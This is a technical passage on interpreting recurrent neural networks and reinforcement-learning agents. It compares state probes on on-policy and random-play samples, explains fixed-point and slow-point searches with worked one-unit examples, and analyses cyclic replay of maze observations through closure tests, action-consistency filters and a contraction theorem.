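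Another of Allchin's results supports this reading. Agents that were also trained to predict the true state reached on-policy gaps of only +0.28 on parity and +0.36 on mod 3. The best PPO result on mod 3 was almost as high, at +0.34. Its shortfall from +0.60 is therefore probably due more to where the agents went than to what their networks failed to store.

Allchin trained five PPO agents on each of the 153 automata in the main comparison, which had three to seven states. In 103 of the automata, every symbol permutes the states, so no symbol sends two different states to the same one. Parity has this property: a 1 swaps even and odd, a 0 leaves the state unchanged, and the agent has to keep a running count. In the other automata, some symbols merge states, so recent symbols may be enough to identify the current state. Of the 103 permutation automata, 86 failed the on-policy state probe,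 compared with 20 of the other 50.

Allchin offers a possible explanation. In parity, a single random symbol late in an episode makes even and odd equally likely, so the final reward carries no information about whether an earlier action was good. The failure rates shouldn't be taken as typical, because Allchin deliberately included many permutation automata of a kind rare among randomly generated ones. Networks that failed to encode the state also seldom earned high reward, with a return of at least 0.85 on only 2 of the 106 automata where this happened.

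A readable state doesn't always guide the agent's actions. In seven networks with the extra state-prediction objective, the interventional probe produced the predicted action in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for edits in random directions. In five networks that learned from reward alone to end a sequence with 101, the probe's range was 4% to 47%, and in two of the five it did no better than the random edits.

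### How the two samples compared

The permutation automata account for the whole net rise in failures from the on-policy to the random-play sample. Failures among them rose from 86 to 93, while failures among the other automata fell from 20 to 19. Total failures also rose when Allchin changed the pass mark, from 86 to 96 at 0.3 and from 116 to 125 at 0.7. With nonlinear probes, they rose from 103 to 109.

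The agents visited at least 93% of the automata's states on average, so the on-policy samples missed few states. The difference came from how often each state occurred, as in the six-state example. For a mod 5 counter, recovery fell from 0.48 on-policy to 0.26 under random play.

Some results did not depend on the sample. On a 20-state automaton for the check digit in retail barcodes, the probes stayed at chance in both samples. In tasks where the state was readable but the agent controlled it poorly, the state remained readable in both. But near the pass mark, a change in recovery from 0.51 to 0.49 can turn a pass into a fail, so it is better to report the scores themselves.

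In an older comparison, *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) probed image encoders on 22 games and also found similar trends whether the frames came from a random agent or a trained one. This suggests that a ranking of methods can be stable across samples, but it is little evidence that any single score is stable. They also dropped variables that barely varied, which would have been the easiest to guess.

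### What agreement and disagreement mean

If recovery is high in both samples, a simple rule can recover the variable across a wide range of histories. Testing whether the network uses the variable requires interventions. If recovery is low in both samples and the capacity test succeeds, training is the likely cause, though a nonlinear probe may still find a code that a linear one misses.

Recovery can be high on-policy and low under random play for at least three reasons. The agent may visit the easily recognised states most often, in which case balanced accuracy should differ much less between the samples. Another variable may stand in for the one of interest, as location does for the signal in the T-maze, and a floor that includes the stand-in will then be about as high as the on-policy score. If neither explanation fits, the network may really encode the variable, but in a way that works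 on familiar histories and fails on others.

The reverse pattern, low recovery on-policy and high recovery under random play, occurred for four of Allchin's automata. One possible reason is that the variable hardly changes in ordinary runs, so a few errors lower recovery sharply. An accuracy of 96% gives a recovery of 0.92 against a majority rate of 50%, but only 0.20 against a majority rate of 95%. A narrow range also weakens correlations. The on-policy sample may also contain too few examples of rare states to train a good probe. To check, the analyst can train the probe on random play and test it on the on-policy states. If it performs well, the network encodes the variable on-policy too.

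Testing a probe on the sample it wasn't trained on can also help rule out a shortcut, because a shortcut from one sample often fails in another. Garg found this with probes for whether a statement is true. On two datasets of number comparisons, a classifier that saw only the text reached 0.97 to 0.99, so high probe scores there are weak evidence. When Garg trained the same kind of classifier on those datasets and tested it on statements about Spanish–English translations, it fell to chance, while the published probes reached 0.97.

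Pooling on-policy and random runs is riskier, since agents of different skill go to different places. According to *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior* (2026), simple, medium and expert policies in simulated physical tasks often occupy separate regions, and several methods could identify the policy from the region alone. A probe for any variable that differs between the two kinds of run could also rely on the region alone.

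### The limits of random play

Random play can put a network into states it never reaches in ordinary use. This risk is small in Allchin's tasks because about half the symbols in ordinary episodes are also random. With two symbols, each has at least a 25% chance of appearing at every step, whatever the agent prefers, so any sequence from random play could also occur on-policy.

In chess, the effect can be large. In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained networks on 10 million human games to output the exact position after every move. The largest versions of four designs were right for 99.95% to 99.99% of positions in new human games. In games of random legal moves, cut to the same lengths as the human games, they were right for 96.60% to 99.03%. One recurrent design scored 98.71% on these shortened games but 61.19% on the longer, full-length random games. These scores measure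 the networks' outputs, but a probe's accuracy could drop similarly. The 61.19% doesn't imply that this network fails to track the board in human games. The gap between 98.71% and 61.19% also shows why an analyst should match the lengths of on-policy and random-play runs before comparing them.

In the maze, random play would change the recorded states even more. An agent that moves at random spends many steps bumping into walls and rarely reaches a goal 18 moves away. The recording would contain few returns to the start and almost no settled laps, so we couldn't use it to test a claim about what the network remembers on its fifth attempt.

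There are compromises between the two samples. Anand and colleagues replaced 20% of their trained agent's actions with random ones. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) studied networks that predict how simple physical systems will move. They used random actions that change smoothly over time to cover a broad range of states. Even with broad coverage, the average still depends on the sample. The networks' prediction errors grew at high velocities, so a sample with more fast motion would give a worse average.

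An analyst can also gradually raise the share of random actions and plot recovery against it. If a single forced detour makes a T-maze probe fail, the probe was probably relying on location, because the rest of the history is still familiar. A slow decline as the runs become less familiar would fit a code that works only near the agent's usual paths.

Random play is unsuitable for variables that the agent's own choices define, such as where it will push a box next, because the agent's plan no longer determines what happens. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore trained its probes for Sokoban on 3,000 of the agent's own episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. It also built new datasets for each stage of training, because the agent's behaviour changed as it learned. This keeps the labels correct, but a probe's score may rise as the agent trains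 partly because the agent has started to visit different states. For a variable that doesn't depend on the agent's plans, such as the position of a box, feeding the same recorded episodes to every version of the network avoids this problem.

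## Finding fixed points and slow points from recorded states

On-policy, settled and random-play samples consist of states that the network passed through. A search for fixed points and slow points starts from such states, but its sample consists of the points where the search ends. Analysts use these points to learn what a network can hold in memory. The network's update is also almost linear close to them, so analysts can calculate the effect of a small disturbance.

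### The search step by step

The easiest way to find a fixed point is to run the network on a constant input until its state stops changing, but this finds only stable ones. It misses saddles, which are fixed points that draw states in along some directions and push them away along others. Saddles matter because they often lie on the boundary between states that lead to different outcomes.

In 2013, Sussillo and Barak, in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed a search that finds stable and unstable points alike. It minimises the speed function

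q(h) = ½ ‖h − f(h, o)‖²

which is half the squared length of the step that the network would take from h. At a fixed point q is zero, and at a slow point it is small. Sussillo and Barak wrote q for networks that change continuously, with a velocity in place of the step, but the method works in the same way for networks that move in steps. For such a network, the analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Choose an input o and hold it constant.
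2. Draw many starting states, usually from recordings of the network at work.
3. From each start, change h little by little so that q falls. The weights stay fixed, and h need not follow the path that the network itself would take.
4. Keep the end points where q is below a threshold.
5. Merge end points that are practically identical.
6. At each remaining point, compute the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small displacement of h changes in one step.
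7. Find the eigenvalues of the Jacobian.

Each eigenvalue λ belongs to a direction, and one step of the network multiplies a small displacement along that direction by λ. If every eigenvalue has a magnitude below 1, all small displacements shrink and the point is stable. If some are above 1 and others below, it is a saddle. A pair of complex eigenvalues means that the displacement also rotates. (In continuous time, the sign of the eigenvalue's real part decides whether a displacement grows.)

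The magnitude also shows how long the network remembers a displacement. The displacement falls to about 37% of its original size after

τ = 1 / |ln |λ||

steps. An eigenvalue of 0.5 gives 1.4 steps and one of 0.99 gives about 100.

### A network with one unit

The smallest useful example is a single unit that can store one bit:

h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + o)

Without input (o = 0), the network has three fixed points, at −0.957, 0 and 0.957. The outer two are the two values of the bit. The Jacobian here is the derivative, which at a fixed point equals 2(1 − h²). At the outer points it is 0.17, so a small disturbance shrinks to about a sixth of its size in one step. At 0 it is 2, so small disturbances double and the point is unstable.

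Starting from 0.3, the network moves away from zero, through 0.54, 0.79 and 0.92, and settles at 0.957. A search started at 0.3 moves toward zero instead, because the speed function q peaks at h = 0.44, where it is about 0.036, and falls from there to h = 0. The search therefore ends at the unstable point at zero, which the network would never reach from 0.3.

The same peak shows why the choice of sample still matters. If states are recorded only while the unit is holding its bit, every search starts and ends near −0.957 or 0.957. The analyst finds both memories but not the boundary between them. Finding the boundary requires recorded states between −0.44 and 0.44, which the unit passes through only while the bit is changing.

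The constant input matters just as much, because once o exceeds about 0.533, the negative memory and the boundary point disappear. With o = 0.6, the only fixed point left is at 0.989, but q has a local minimum at −0.741, where one step changes the state by only 0.034. Sussillo and Barak call such a place a ghost of a fixed point. If the unit starts at −0.957 and the input stays at 0.6, it takes twelve steps to become positive, and six of the states it passes through lie between −0.82 and −0.62. An analyst who kept only exact fixed points could not explain this delay.

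### Choosing the starting states

Sussillo and Barak's main example was a larger version of this memory, a network of 1,000 units that stored three bits. Occasional pulses of +1 or −1 arrived on three inputs, and each output had to hold the sign of its own input's last pulse. To collect starting states, they drove the network through every transition between its eight memories and drew 600 states at random from the trajectories.

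The search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each memory. Another 16 were saddles with one unstable direction, and the last two had four unstable directions each and no obvious use. To check that the saddles mattered, Sussillo and Barak took one transition and gradually raised the pulse strength from 0 to 1. The network came closer and closer to the saddle and then switched to the other memory. If they had started only from states recorded during periods of rest, most searches would probably have ended at the eight memories.

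A much smaller set of starting points can be enough for a narrow question. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained networks of 100 units to switch between four rhythms in response to a brief pulse. In one network, mostly the same units produced the beta rhythm (14 to 29 Hz) and the gamma rhythm (30 to 50 Hz), and the researchers wanted to know what set the frequency. For each rhythm, they used six starting points: the network's average activity and five copies of it with tiny random changes.

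For each rhythm, all six starting states led to the same unstable fixed point. Disturbances grow while rotating at 27.7 Hz near the beta fixed point and at 34.4 Hz near the gamma one. When Yamaguti and Nakamura let the network run freely from its average activity in each rhythm, it oscillated at 26.6 Hz for beta and 32.0 Hz for gamma, close to these predictions. Both searches used the same weights and zero input, so the starting states alone determined which point each search found. We can't tell from six starts so close together how many other fixed points the network has.

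The same issue arises in *JEDI*, where Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues (2026) fit recurrent networks to recorded neural activity and then look for fixed points in the fitted networks. They tested the method on activity from an artificial network trained to remember a direction, and treated each of the four periods in a trial as a separate system with its own constant input. But the input was the same before the stimulus appeared and while the network was remembering it. The trained network therefore has the same fixed points in both periods, and if a search finds different ones, the difference comes from the states where the search started.

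Using more starts helps find points that few searches reach. In *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space*, Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2024) used more than 25,000 starts for networks with only 10 or 16 units. The networks classified sentences into seven types of request, and the starts came from states they visited on test sentences. However, more starts won't find a point that none of the recorded states leads to. For a maze agent, it is therefore worth running separate searches from settled, exploratory and random-play states and comparing the results. Any saddles that the exploratory starts find and the settled ones miss may be where the agent switches between routes.

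### The line attractor in sentiment networks

The best-known result of this method comes from networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) started their searches from states that matched those the networks visited while reading. They found about 500 approximate fixed points for each architecture, spread along a curve. Positive words pushed the hidden state towards one end of the curve and negative words towards the other, while neutral words hardly moved it. In effect, the network stored a running count of positive and negative words as the hidden state's position along the curve.

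The eigenvalues supported this account. In a network trained on Yelp reviews, the slowest direction kept information for roughly 1,000 words and the next two for about 100. Reviews averaged about 175 words, so only a few directions could carry information from beginning to end. Similar structures appeared in four architectures and three collections of reviews.

When fixed points form a continuous line, each search ends somewhere along it, so more starting states produce more points. Merging duplicates only determines how densely the points cover the line. The figure of 500 is therefore not a count of separate memories, and an analyst should report the line's shape and length instead.

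The line didn't account for everything the networks did, either. A linear approximation around the nearest fixed point predicted the next hidden state with an error of about 10%, but the errors accumulated, and a network that used only this approximation classified reviews much less accurately. Counting words also ignores their order, and Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) found in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* that shuffling the words of each review lowered accuracy by about 4%.

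They started their own search from 10,000 hidden states that the network visited on test reviews, and again found the line. Words such as "not" and "extremely" pushed the hidden state off the line for 5 to 10 steps, during which the network responded differently to the words that followed. Plots of the first two principal components didn't show these excursions. When the researchers removed the directions in which the excursions occurred from the hidden state, accuracy dropped to about the level for shuffled reviews, whereas removing three random directions made almost no difference. A sample of fixed points contains none of the states from these excursions, although the network can't process "not bad" correctly without them.

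### How slow is slow enough

Studies define q slightly differently, so their thresholds are easier to compare when expressed as the longest step a network may take from an accepted point.

| Study | Quantity | Threshold | Longest accepted step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maheswaranathan and colleagues | squared step divided by the number of units N | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁴ × √N |
| Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues | half the squared step | 10⁻⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
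| Yamaguti and Nakamura | squared step | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Jamkhandi and colleagues, monkey motor cortex | squared step | 10⁻⁹ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Jamkhandi and colleagues, memory task | squared step | 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ |

The last two rows are based on the assumption that the "speed tolerance" in *JEDI* applies to the squared step. If it does, the longest step allowed under the strictest threshold is more than 4,000 times shorter than the longest allowed in the intent-detection study.

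A stricter threshold can discard slow points that the network uses. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 100 units to output the average of the last two pulses it had received, which required remembering two numbers. The search found a two-dimensional sheet of slow points, one dimension for each number, and only two points on it where the network's state barely moved. Even those may have been ghosts, but q there was around 10⁻²¹, too small to matter in practice. The state drifted slowly across the sheet when the network was run for 1,000 seconds from other points on it. The pulses arrived at most 30 seconds apart, so the network never needed to hold its memory for that long. An analyst who kept only the two slowest points would have missed the sheet that stored the memory.

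A looser threshold makes the linear approximation less reliable. Sussillo and Barak require that, for displacements of the size of interest, the linear effect be larger than both the drift at the point and the curvature that the approximation ignores. They plotted the sheet using values of q up to 10⁻⁴. But when they replaced the network with a patchwork of linear approximations, they used 2,000 points with q just below 10⁻¹⁰ to balance accuracy against coverage of the sheet.

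How long the memory has to last is a more practical guide. A state that moves 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ per step in a constant direction covers about 0.035 in 250 steps, the time the maze agent typically needs to settle on a route. That drift is harmless if states with different meanings are 1 apart, but not if they are 0.05 apart.

A whole network can also update slowly. In Yamaguti and Nakamura's networks, each unit initially covered only 2% of the distance to its new value per step, so a step of 10⁻⁵ could mean that the unit was still 5 × 10⁻⁴ away. Nearly closed gates have the same effect in a GRU. A small q may then reflect closed gates across a large region more than anything specific to that point. The analyst can check this by also computing q for the starting states, because a slow point that matters should usually be much slower than the recorded states around it.

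### Constant inputs and unvisited points

Each fixed point is specific to a particular input. In another of Sussillo and Barak's examples, a network of 200 units produced a sine wave, and a constant input set its frequency to one of 51 values. They included the input for that frequency in each search and found a fixed point in the middle of each oscillation. These points did not exist without the input. The network's state circled them at a distance, so no recording of its ordinary runs would contain them.

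These distant fixed points were still informative. Each had two unstable directions, in which disturbances rotated as they grew, at a speed that closely matched the frequency of the wave. Along all 51 trajectories, the linear effect was at least twice as large as the leading correction to it, so the linear approximation held even far from the fixed points. For the four slowest waves, the search also found a second fixed point outside the oscillation, which Sussillo and Barak set aside. Whether the dynamics around a point predict something the network does is a better reason to keep or discard it than distance alone.

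Networks that read text never receive a constant input. For the search, researchers usually set the input to zero, which doesn't correspond to any word. Maheswaranathan and colleagues repeated their analysis with the average of all word vectors and got the same results, but this was a weak test because the average was itself almost zero.

A search at zero input can miss states that a network uses to compute its answer, as probably happened with the intent-detection networks. A GRU with 16 units had three stable points, three saddles with one unstable direction and one saddle with more than one. Its hidden states at the ends of sentences formed seven clear clusters, one for each type of request. Since there are more clusters than stable points, the network probably computes its answer from states that are still changing when the sentence ends. If it kept running without input, several clusters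 would end up at the same point.

Choosing the input is harder for a maze agent. If the code for an open cell is 0, a zero input represents a patch without obstacles rather than no observation. The analyst could run a separate search for each patch on the agent's route, but an 18-move route may have 18 different patches and so 18 different sets of fixed points. The agent sees each patch for only one step, so its hidden state may never come close to any of these fixed points.

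### Relaxing the states of a moving agent

Xu and Barak (2020), in *Implementing Inductive Bias for Different Navigation Tasks Through Diverse RNN Attractors*, worked around this problem for an agent in an arena of 15 by 15 cells. The agent saw only the eight cells around it and had to reach a reward in one of two places, and a separate signal indicated which one. Its 512-unit network also received the agent's last action as input.

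Xu and Barak compared three types of network. Before any training on rewards, they trained PosNet to track the agent's position and MemNet to remember which wall the agent had last touched, while RandNet kept its random weights. They then trained only the output weights on each navigation task, so the internal dynamics did not change.

To find slow points, they moved the agent around the arena and recorded its hidden states, labelling each with the position and the last wall. They then ran the network from each recorded state for some extra steps, feeding back the average of the four possible actions instead of a real one. Moves in opposite directions presumably cancel out, so the network receives something like "no movement". Unlike a search that minimises q, this relaxation follows the network's own dynamics, so it leads towards stable structures and will generally miss saddles.

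It is difficult to decide when to stop the relaxation. After too few steps, the states still carry traces of recent movement, but after too many, they collect at a few especially stable points and lose the information they held. Xu and Barak chose the number of steps by testing how accurately the relaxed states could be used to estimate the agent's position. For each number of steps, they took hidden states from new runs, found the 15 nearest relaxed states and estimated the position from those states' labels. In PosNet, accuracy began to fall at around 25 steps, which they took as a sign that further relaxation led to irrelevant fixed points.

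The three networks turned out very differently:

- In PosNet, the slow points formed a smooth surface on which nearby points stood for nearby positions. It was closer to four overlapping maps than to one, because the last wall also affected where a state ended up.
- In MemNet, the states collected at four separate points, one for each wall, and contained no map of the arena. These points were slower than PosNet's.
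- In RandNet, relaxation didn't lead to slow points at all.

These differences matched what the agents could do. PosNet agents coped better with obstacles that changed from trial to trial, and MemNet agents coped better with arenas stretched to a new size. Some RandNet agents also performed reasonably well, apparently with a brief memory of the last wall that faded as they moved. A network may therefore have memory even if no slow points are found, because it may only need to remember things for a few steps.

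If the stopping rule uses position to decide how long to relax the states, it is less surprising that the relaxed states encode position. Testing on new runs protects against chance matches but not against this selection. An analyst could plot the accuracy for several variables against the number of steps, as Xu and Barak did for position and the last wall, and report the range of steps over which the conclusions hold. The averaged action is also an input that the agent never receives in normal use, so the network's response to it may be unusual.

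This method doesn't directly apply to Li and Liu's maze agent because its network receives only the patch of cells around the agent, not an action. Averaging several patches would produce cells that are partly open and partly blocked. Replaying a whole lap of real observations avoids such artificial inputs, but it usually produces repeating cycles instead of fixed points.

### Exact search in piecewise-linear networks

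For some networks, the analyst can find every fixed point without any starting states. This works when each unit's response consists of straight segments, as in the common rectified linear unit, which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. Take a single unit with the update

h(t+1) = max(0, 2h(t) − 1)

If the unit is off, its next value is 0, which keeps it off, so h = 0 is a fixed point. If it is on, a fixed point must satisfy h = 2h − 1, which gives h = 1, and that value keeps it on. The unit therefore has exactly two fixed points. The point at 0 is stable, and the point at 1 is unstable because the slope there is 2.

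With N units, each of which can be on or off, there are 2ᴺ cases. For 128 units that is about 3 × 10³⁸, far too many to check. Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, showed that most of these cases can't occur if the recurrent weights confine the network's activity to a space with only a few dimensions. In a plane, for instance, each unit switches on or off along a straight line, and 128 lines divide a plane into at most

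1 + 128 + (128 × 127)/2 = 8,257

regions. The analyst solves two linear equations for each region and checks whether the solution lies inside it.

Pals and colleagues tried this on a network that had learned to remember an angle and found 17 fixed points. They then gave an approximate search method, published by other researchers in 2023, the same amount of computation (measured in matrix inversions) and ran it 20 times. It generally failed to find all 17, and without the exact answer, nobody running it would have known that points were missing. The approximate method can be faster for some networks, and it improved when they restricted it to the regions the activity could reach.

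Exact search has limits too. It only works on piecewise-linear networks, so it can't be used on the maze agents' GRUs, whose responses are curved. An analyst could fit a piecewise-linear network to recorded activity, but the search would then find the fixed points of the fitted network rather than those of the original. Exact search also misses slow points that aren't true fixed points, like the ghost in the one-unit example and most of the sheet in the averaging network. Even a complete list of fixed points doesn't show which ones affect the network's behaviour. To find out, the analyst has to check which points the network approaches or circles in recorded runs.

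### Language models that reapply their layers

Some language models apply the same block of layers several times before they produce the next word. If the model feeds the encoded text e into the block at every repetition, its state changes according to

h(k+1) = f(h(k), e)

where k counts repetitions and h includes the states at every position in the text that is still changing. The input stays constant by design, so an analyst doesn't have to invent one. The length of the step from h(k) to h(k+1) already shows how close the model is to a fixed point, and the analyst can plot it for each word.

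If the steps shrink towards zero, the states at late repetitions are nearly identical. One of them is enough to study the result, while the early ones show how the model got there. If the state goes round a loop, a single repetition gives only an arbitrary point on the loop, so the analyst should record at least one full loop. If the state keeps drifting, a finding may hold only for the repetition it came from. It is safest in every case to stay within the number of repetitions the model uses in practice, since a fixed point reached only after hundreds more may play no part in its answers.

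## Sampling repeating cycles by replaying observations

A fixed-point search holds the input constant, but a maze agent on a settled route sees a new patch of cells at almost every step. Li and Liu instead used cyclic stimulation, which replays the observations from a whole route in a loop. The network usually settles into a repeating sequence of hidden states, which the analyst saves as the sample. The sample contains no states from exploration, and the procedure works for thousands of routes. The result is hard to interpret, however, because many networks that have learned nothing also produce repeating states when their input repeats.

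### The joint state and the closure test

Li and colleagues also treat the network and the maze as one system, but they give resets a rule of their own. The joint state x(t) = (s(t), h(t)) combines the state of the environment, s, with the hidden state, h, and changes as follows:

x(t+1) = flow(x(t)) if s(t) is not in D

x(t+1) = jump(x(t)) if s(t) is in D

D is the set of environment states that end an attempt, such as the goal cell. The flow is an ordinary step, and the jump is the reset:

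jump(goal, h) = (start, h)

If attempts can time out, s must also include a step counter. Otherwise two identical joint states could have different futures.

A cycle with period T satisfies x(t+T) = x(t) at every step. The closure test measures how far the hidden state is from its old value after one lap:

closure error = ‖h(T) − h(0)‖

A small closure error after one lap does not prove that the state has reached the cycle. If each lap removes only 7% of the remaining distance to the cycle, a closure error of 10⁻⁵ means the state is still about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ away. A slowly drifting state can also have a small closure error without approaching any cycle. The analyst should therefore check that the error keeps shrinking over several laps.

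### The replay procedure

The version in the follow-up has six steps:

1. Let the trained agent settle in a maze, then record the observations o(1) to o(T) and the actions a(1) to a(T) of one lap.
2. Draw 100,000 random hidden states, with each activation taken from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
3. From each of these states, run the network for 1,000 steps on the recorded observations, going back to o(1) after each o(T). This is an open loop, so the network's outputs have no effect on what it receives.
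4. Run one more lap and save the hidden state and the most likely action at every step.
5. Discard the orbit if its closure error is above a threshold.
6. Keep the orbit only if all T actions match the recorded ones.

The last step is the action-consistency filter. For a 128-unit GRU, the whole procedure takes about five trillion multiplications, which is a small job for a graphics processor.

Li and colleagues report closure errors of around 10⁻⁵ for the orbits they kept. Since the threshold in step 5 limits these errors, the share of orbits that fail the threshold would be more informative about the network.

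The printed algorithm can fail the closure test even when the network is on a perfect cycle, because it restarts at o(1) after 1,000 warm-up steps, and 1,000 is not a multiple of most periods. With an 18-step lap, the warm-up ends on o(10), so the restart skips eight observations. A warm-up of 56 full laps, or 1,008 steps, avoids this. The algorithm also reads each action from the hidden state before the update with o(t), whereas the maze agent chooses its move after the update. The recorded and replayed actions must follow the same convention. To catch both mistakes, the analyst can start the replay from the hidden state recorded at the beginning of the settled lap. The orbit should then close and reproduce the recorded actions.

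The closure test can also miss repetition. The one-unit network h(t+1) = tanh(−2h(t)) alternates between 0.957 and −0.957 even though its input never changes. A larger network may likewise repeat only every two laps, so it makes sense to test for closure after 2T and 3T too.

The random starting states are almost certainly ones that an agent whose hidden state starts at zero could never reach. The new values that a GRU proposes always lie between −1 and 1. *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks* (Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini, 2020) shows that activations within that range never leave it, and that activations outside it enter it after a finite number of steps. When 128 activations are drawn from a normal distribution, at least one is practically certain to lie outside the range. The warm-up brings the activations into range, but the share of starts that end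 on a particular orbit still depends on how the analyst drew them. Starts taken from recorded exploratory states would better indicate where the agent is likely to end up.

### Why a repeated input produces a cycle

Li and colleagues explain the cycles with a theorem about contraction. Suppose there is a closed region C of hidden states with two properties. First, no replayed observation takes a state in C out of C. Second, every update brings any two states in C closer together by at least a fixed factor λ below 1:

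‖f(h, o) − f(h′, o)‖ ≤ λ ‖h − h′‖

Then the replayed observations lead every state in C to the same cycle. The proof goes as follows:

1. Let S(h) be the state that the network reaches after one full lap from h. Each of the T updates shrinks distances by at least λ, so a lap shrinks them by at least λᵀ.
2. Start anywhere in C and record the state once per lap. Each gap between successive records is at most λᵀ times the previous gap. Such gaps add up to a finite total, so the records approach a limit h*, which lies in C because C is closed.
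3. One more lap doesn't change the limit, so S(h*) = h*. A network that starts at h* is back there after T steps, and the states in between form a cycle.
4. Suppose a second state in C also returned to itself after a lap. A lap would have to shrink its distance from h* and also leave that distance unchanged, which is possible only if the distance is zero. The cycle is therefore unique.
5. After k laps, the distance between any other starting state and the cycle is at most λᵏᵀ times what it was.

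A network with a single activation shows this at work:

h(t+1) = 0.5h(t) + u(t)

with the inputs 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. If h is x before the input 1, it is 0.5x + 1 afterwards, and 0.25x + 0.5 after the following 0. Setting this equal to x gives x = 2/3, so the cycle alternates between 2/3 and 4/3. From h = 10, the network goes through 6, 3, 2.5, 1.25, 1.625 and 0.8125. Each step halves the distance to the cycle, so the error shrinks fourfold per period.

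This untrained network settles into a cycle because its input repeats and the effect of its starting state fades. Li and Liu argue that a loop which reappears from many starting states under cyclic stimulation is an internalised strategy. But any contractive network would produce such a loop, even if the repeated observations came from a route that no competent agent would take.

### What the action filter adds

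The filter takes the environment into account again. Suppose the inputs in the example come from a world with two cells, where the agent observes 1 in cell A and 0 in cell B. To observe 1, 0, 1, 0, the agent has to move at every step. Suppose it moves when its hidden state is above a threshold and stays otherwise.

With a threshold of 0.5, both 2/3 and 4/3 lead to a move, so the orbit passes the filter. With a threshold of 1, the agent would not move at 2/3, so the orbit fails. The hidden states and the rate of contraction are the same in both cases.

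Li and colleagues call a stable orbit that fails the filter a ghost orbit. Ghost orbits are unrelated to the ghosts of fixed points that slow a network down. In their maze example, the orbits that passed formed a few isolated clusters among many ghost orbits.

An orbit that passes corresponds to a real cycle of agent and maze, provided that the maze doesn't change and the agent always takes its most likely action. If the agent begins at the starting position with the matching hidden state, its first action is the recorded one, so its next observation is too, and the same holds at every later step. At the end of the cycle, both the position and the hidden state are back where they began. If the chosen action is always clearly more likely than the others, a small enough disturbance changes no action, and the running agent recovers just as the replayed network does.

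An agent released on a ghost orbit leaves the recorded route at its first wrong action, but it may still settle into a different cycle. In the two-cell world with a threshold of 1, an agent that starts in cell A with h = 2/3 soon repeats the actions stay, move, move, while its hidden state cycles through 6/7, 10/7 and 12/7. It observes 1, 1, 0, and this orbit would pass the filter if the analyst recorded and replayed those observations.

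An orbit is very unlikely to pass by luck, because four possible moves at each of 18 steps give about 7 × 10¹⁰ action sequences. But passing does not prove that the hidden state holds a map or a plan, because if every patch on the route looks different, an agent could choose all the right moves from the current patch alone.

### Several orbits from one recording

The 100,000 starts ended on many different orbits, so the network is not contractive over the whole range of its hidden states. If it were, they would all have ended on the same orbit. Each stable orbit can have its own contractive region, and the theorem applies separately within each region.

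This also casts doubt on the follow-up's description of ghost orbits as mere echoes of the input. The network received the same observations in every orbit, so if the orbits only echoed the input, they would be the same from every starting state. The differences between them must come from something the network kept from its starting state.

In *Echoes of the Past*, Ortega and Rossmannek (2025) separate several properties that people often treat as interchangeable when describing whether a driven network forgets its starting state. A network has the echo state property if exactly one sequence of hidden states is compatible with each input sequence that extends infinitely far into the past. It has the state forgetting property if the same inputs bring the hidden states from any two starts ever closer together. Both definitions cover all permitted input sequences, whereas a replay experiment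 tests only one. If every start ends on the same orbit, the network forgets its starting state under those observations, but it might not under others.

*The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks* (Ceni, Ashwin and colleagues, 2020) defines the echo index as the number of stable responses to a given input sequence. More than one response can be useful. For example, a network that adds numbers modulo N must respond to the same inputs in N different ways, depending on the initial value. In *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors*, Ceni, Ashwin and Livi (2019) studied a network that stores two bits and therefore needs four stable states when there is no input. They consider the echo state property unsuitable for such tasks.

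A maze agent may need several responses to the same observations, because two mazes can show it the same patches along a corridor but require different turns at the end. Some ghost orbits may therefore hold the memory of another maze where their actions would be right. An analyst could test this by releasing the agent from a ghost orbit in many mazes and checking whether it settles unusually fast in some of them.

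The replay can also separate the effect of memory from that of input, but only if the analyst keeps the ghost orbits, which the filter rejects. A ghost orbit and an orbit that passes the filter can have identical observations at a step but different actions, so the observations cannot explain the difference.

The order of the observations matters as well. The one-unit memory from the fixed-point search,

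h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + o)

forgets its starting state if o stays at 0.6 or at −0.6 for long enough. But if these two inputs alternate at every step, there are two stable cycles. One alternates between 0.98 and 0.88 and the other between −0.98 and −0.88, so the unit keeps its bit indefinitely. The reason is that switching sign takes about twelve steps, and neither input lasts that long. If each input lasts 20 steps, the unit switches every time and only one cycle remains.

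*Transitions in echo index and dependence on input repetitions* (Ashwin and Ceni, 2023) analyses this effect in general. The number of stable responses can depend on how many times each input repeats before the next one arrives. Weak inputs leave as many stable responses as the network has attractors without input, while strong inputs leave only one. A maze agent could therefore keep a memory on a winding route but lose it in a long, uniform corridor. It is therefore safer to replay several kinds of route before concluding whether the network retains the memory.

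### Checking whether a cycle is contractive

To show that the theorem applies, Li and colleagues examined 50 successive hidden states of a trained maze agent. At each one, they computed the eigenvalues of the Jacobian of

F(h) = tanh(Wh + b) − h

and found that all the real parts were negative. They conclude that the whole cycle lies in a contractive region. The check has three weaknesses.

The formula leaves out the observations and the GRU's gates, both of which affect contraction. In the one-unit memory, a small disturbance at h = 0 doubles in one step if the input is 0 but shrinks to about a seventh of its size if the input is 2.

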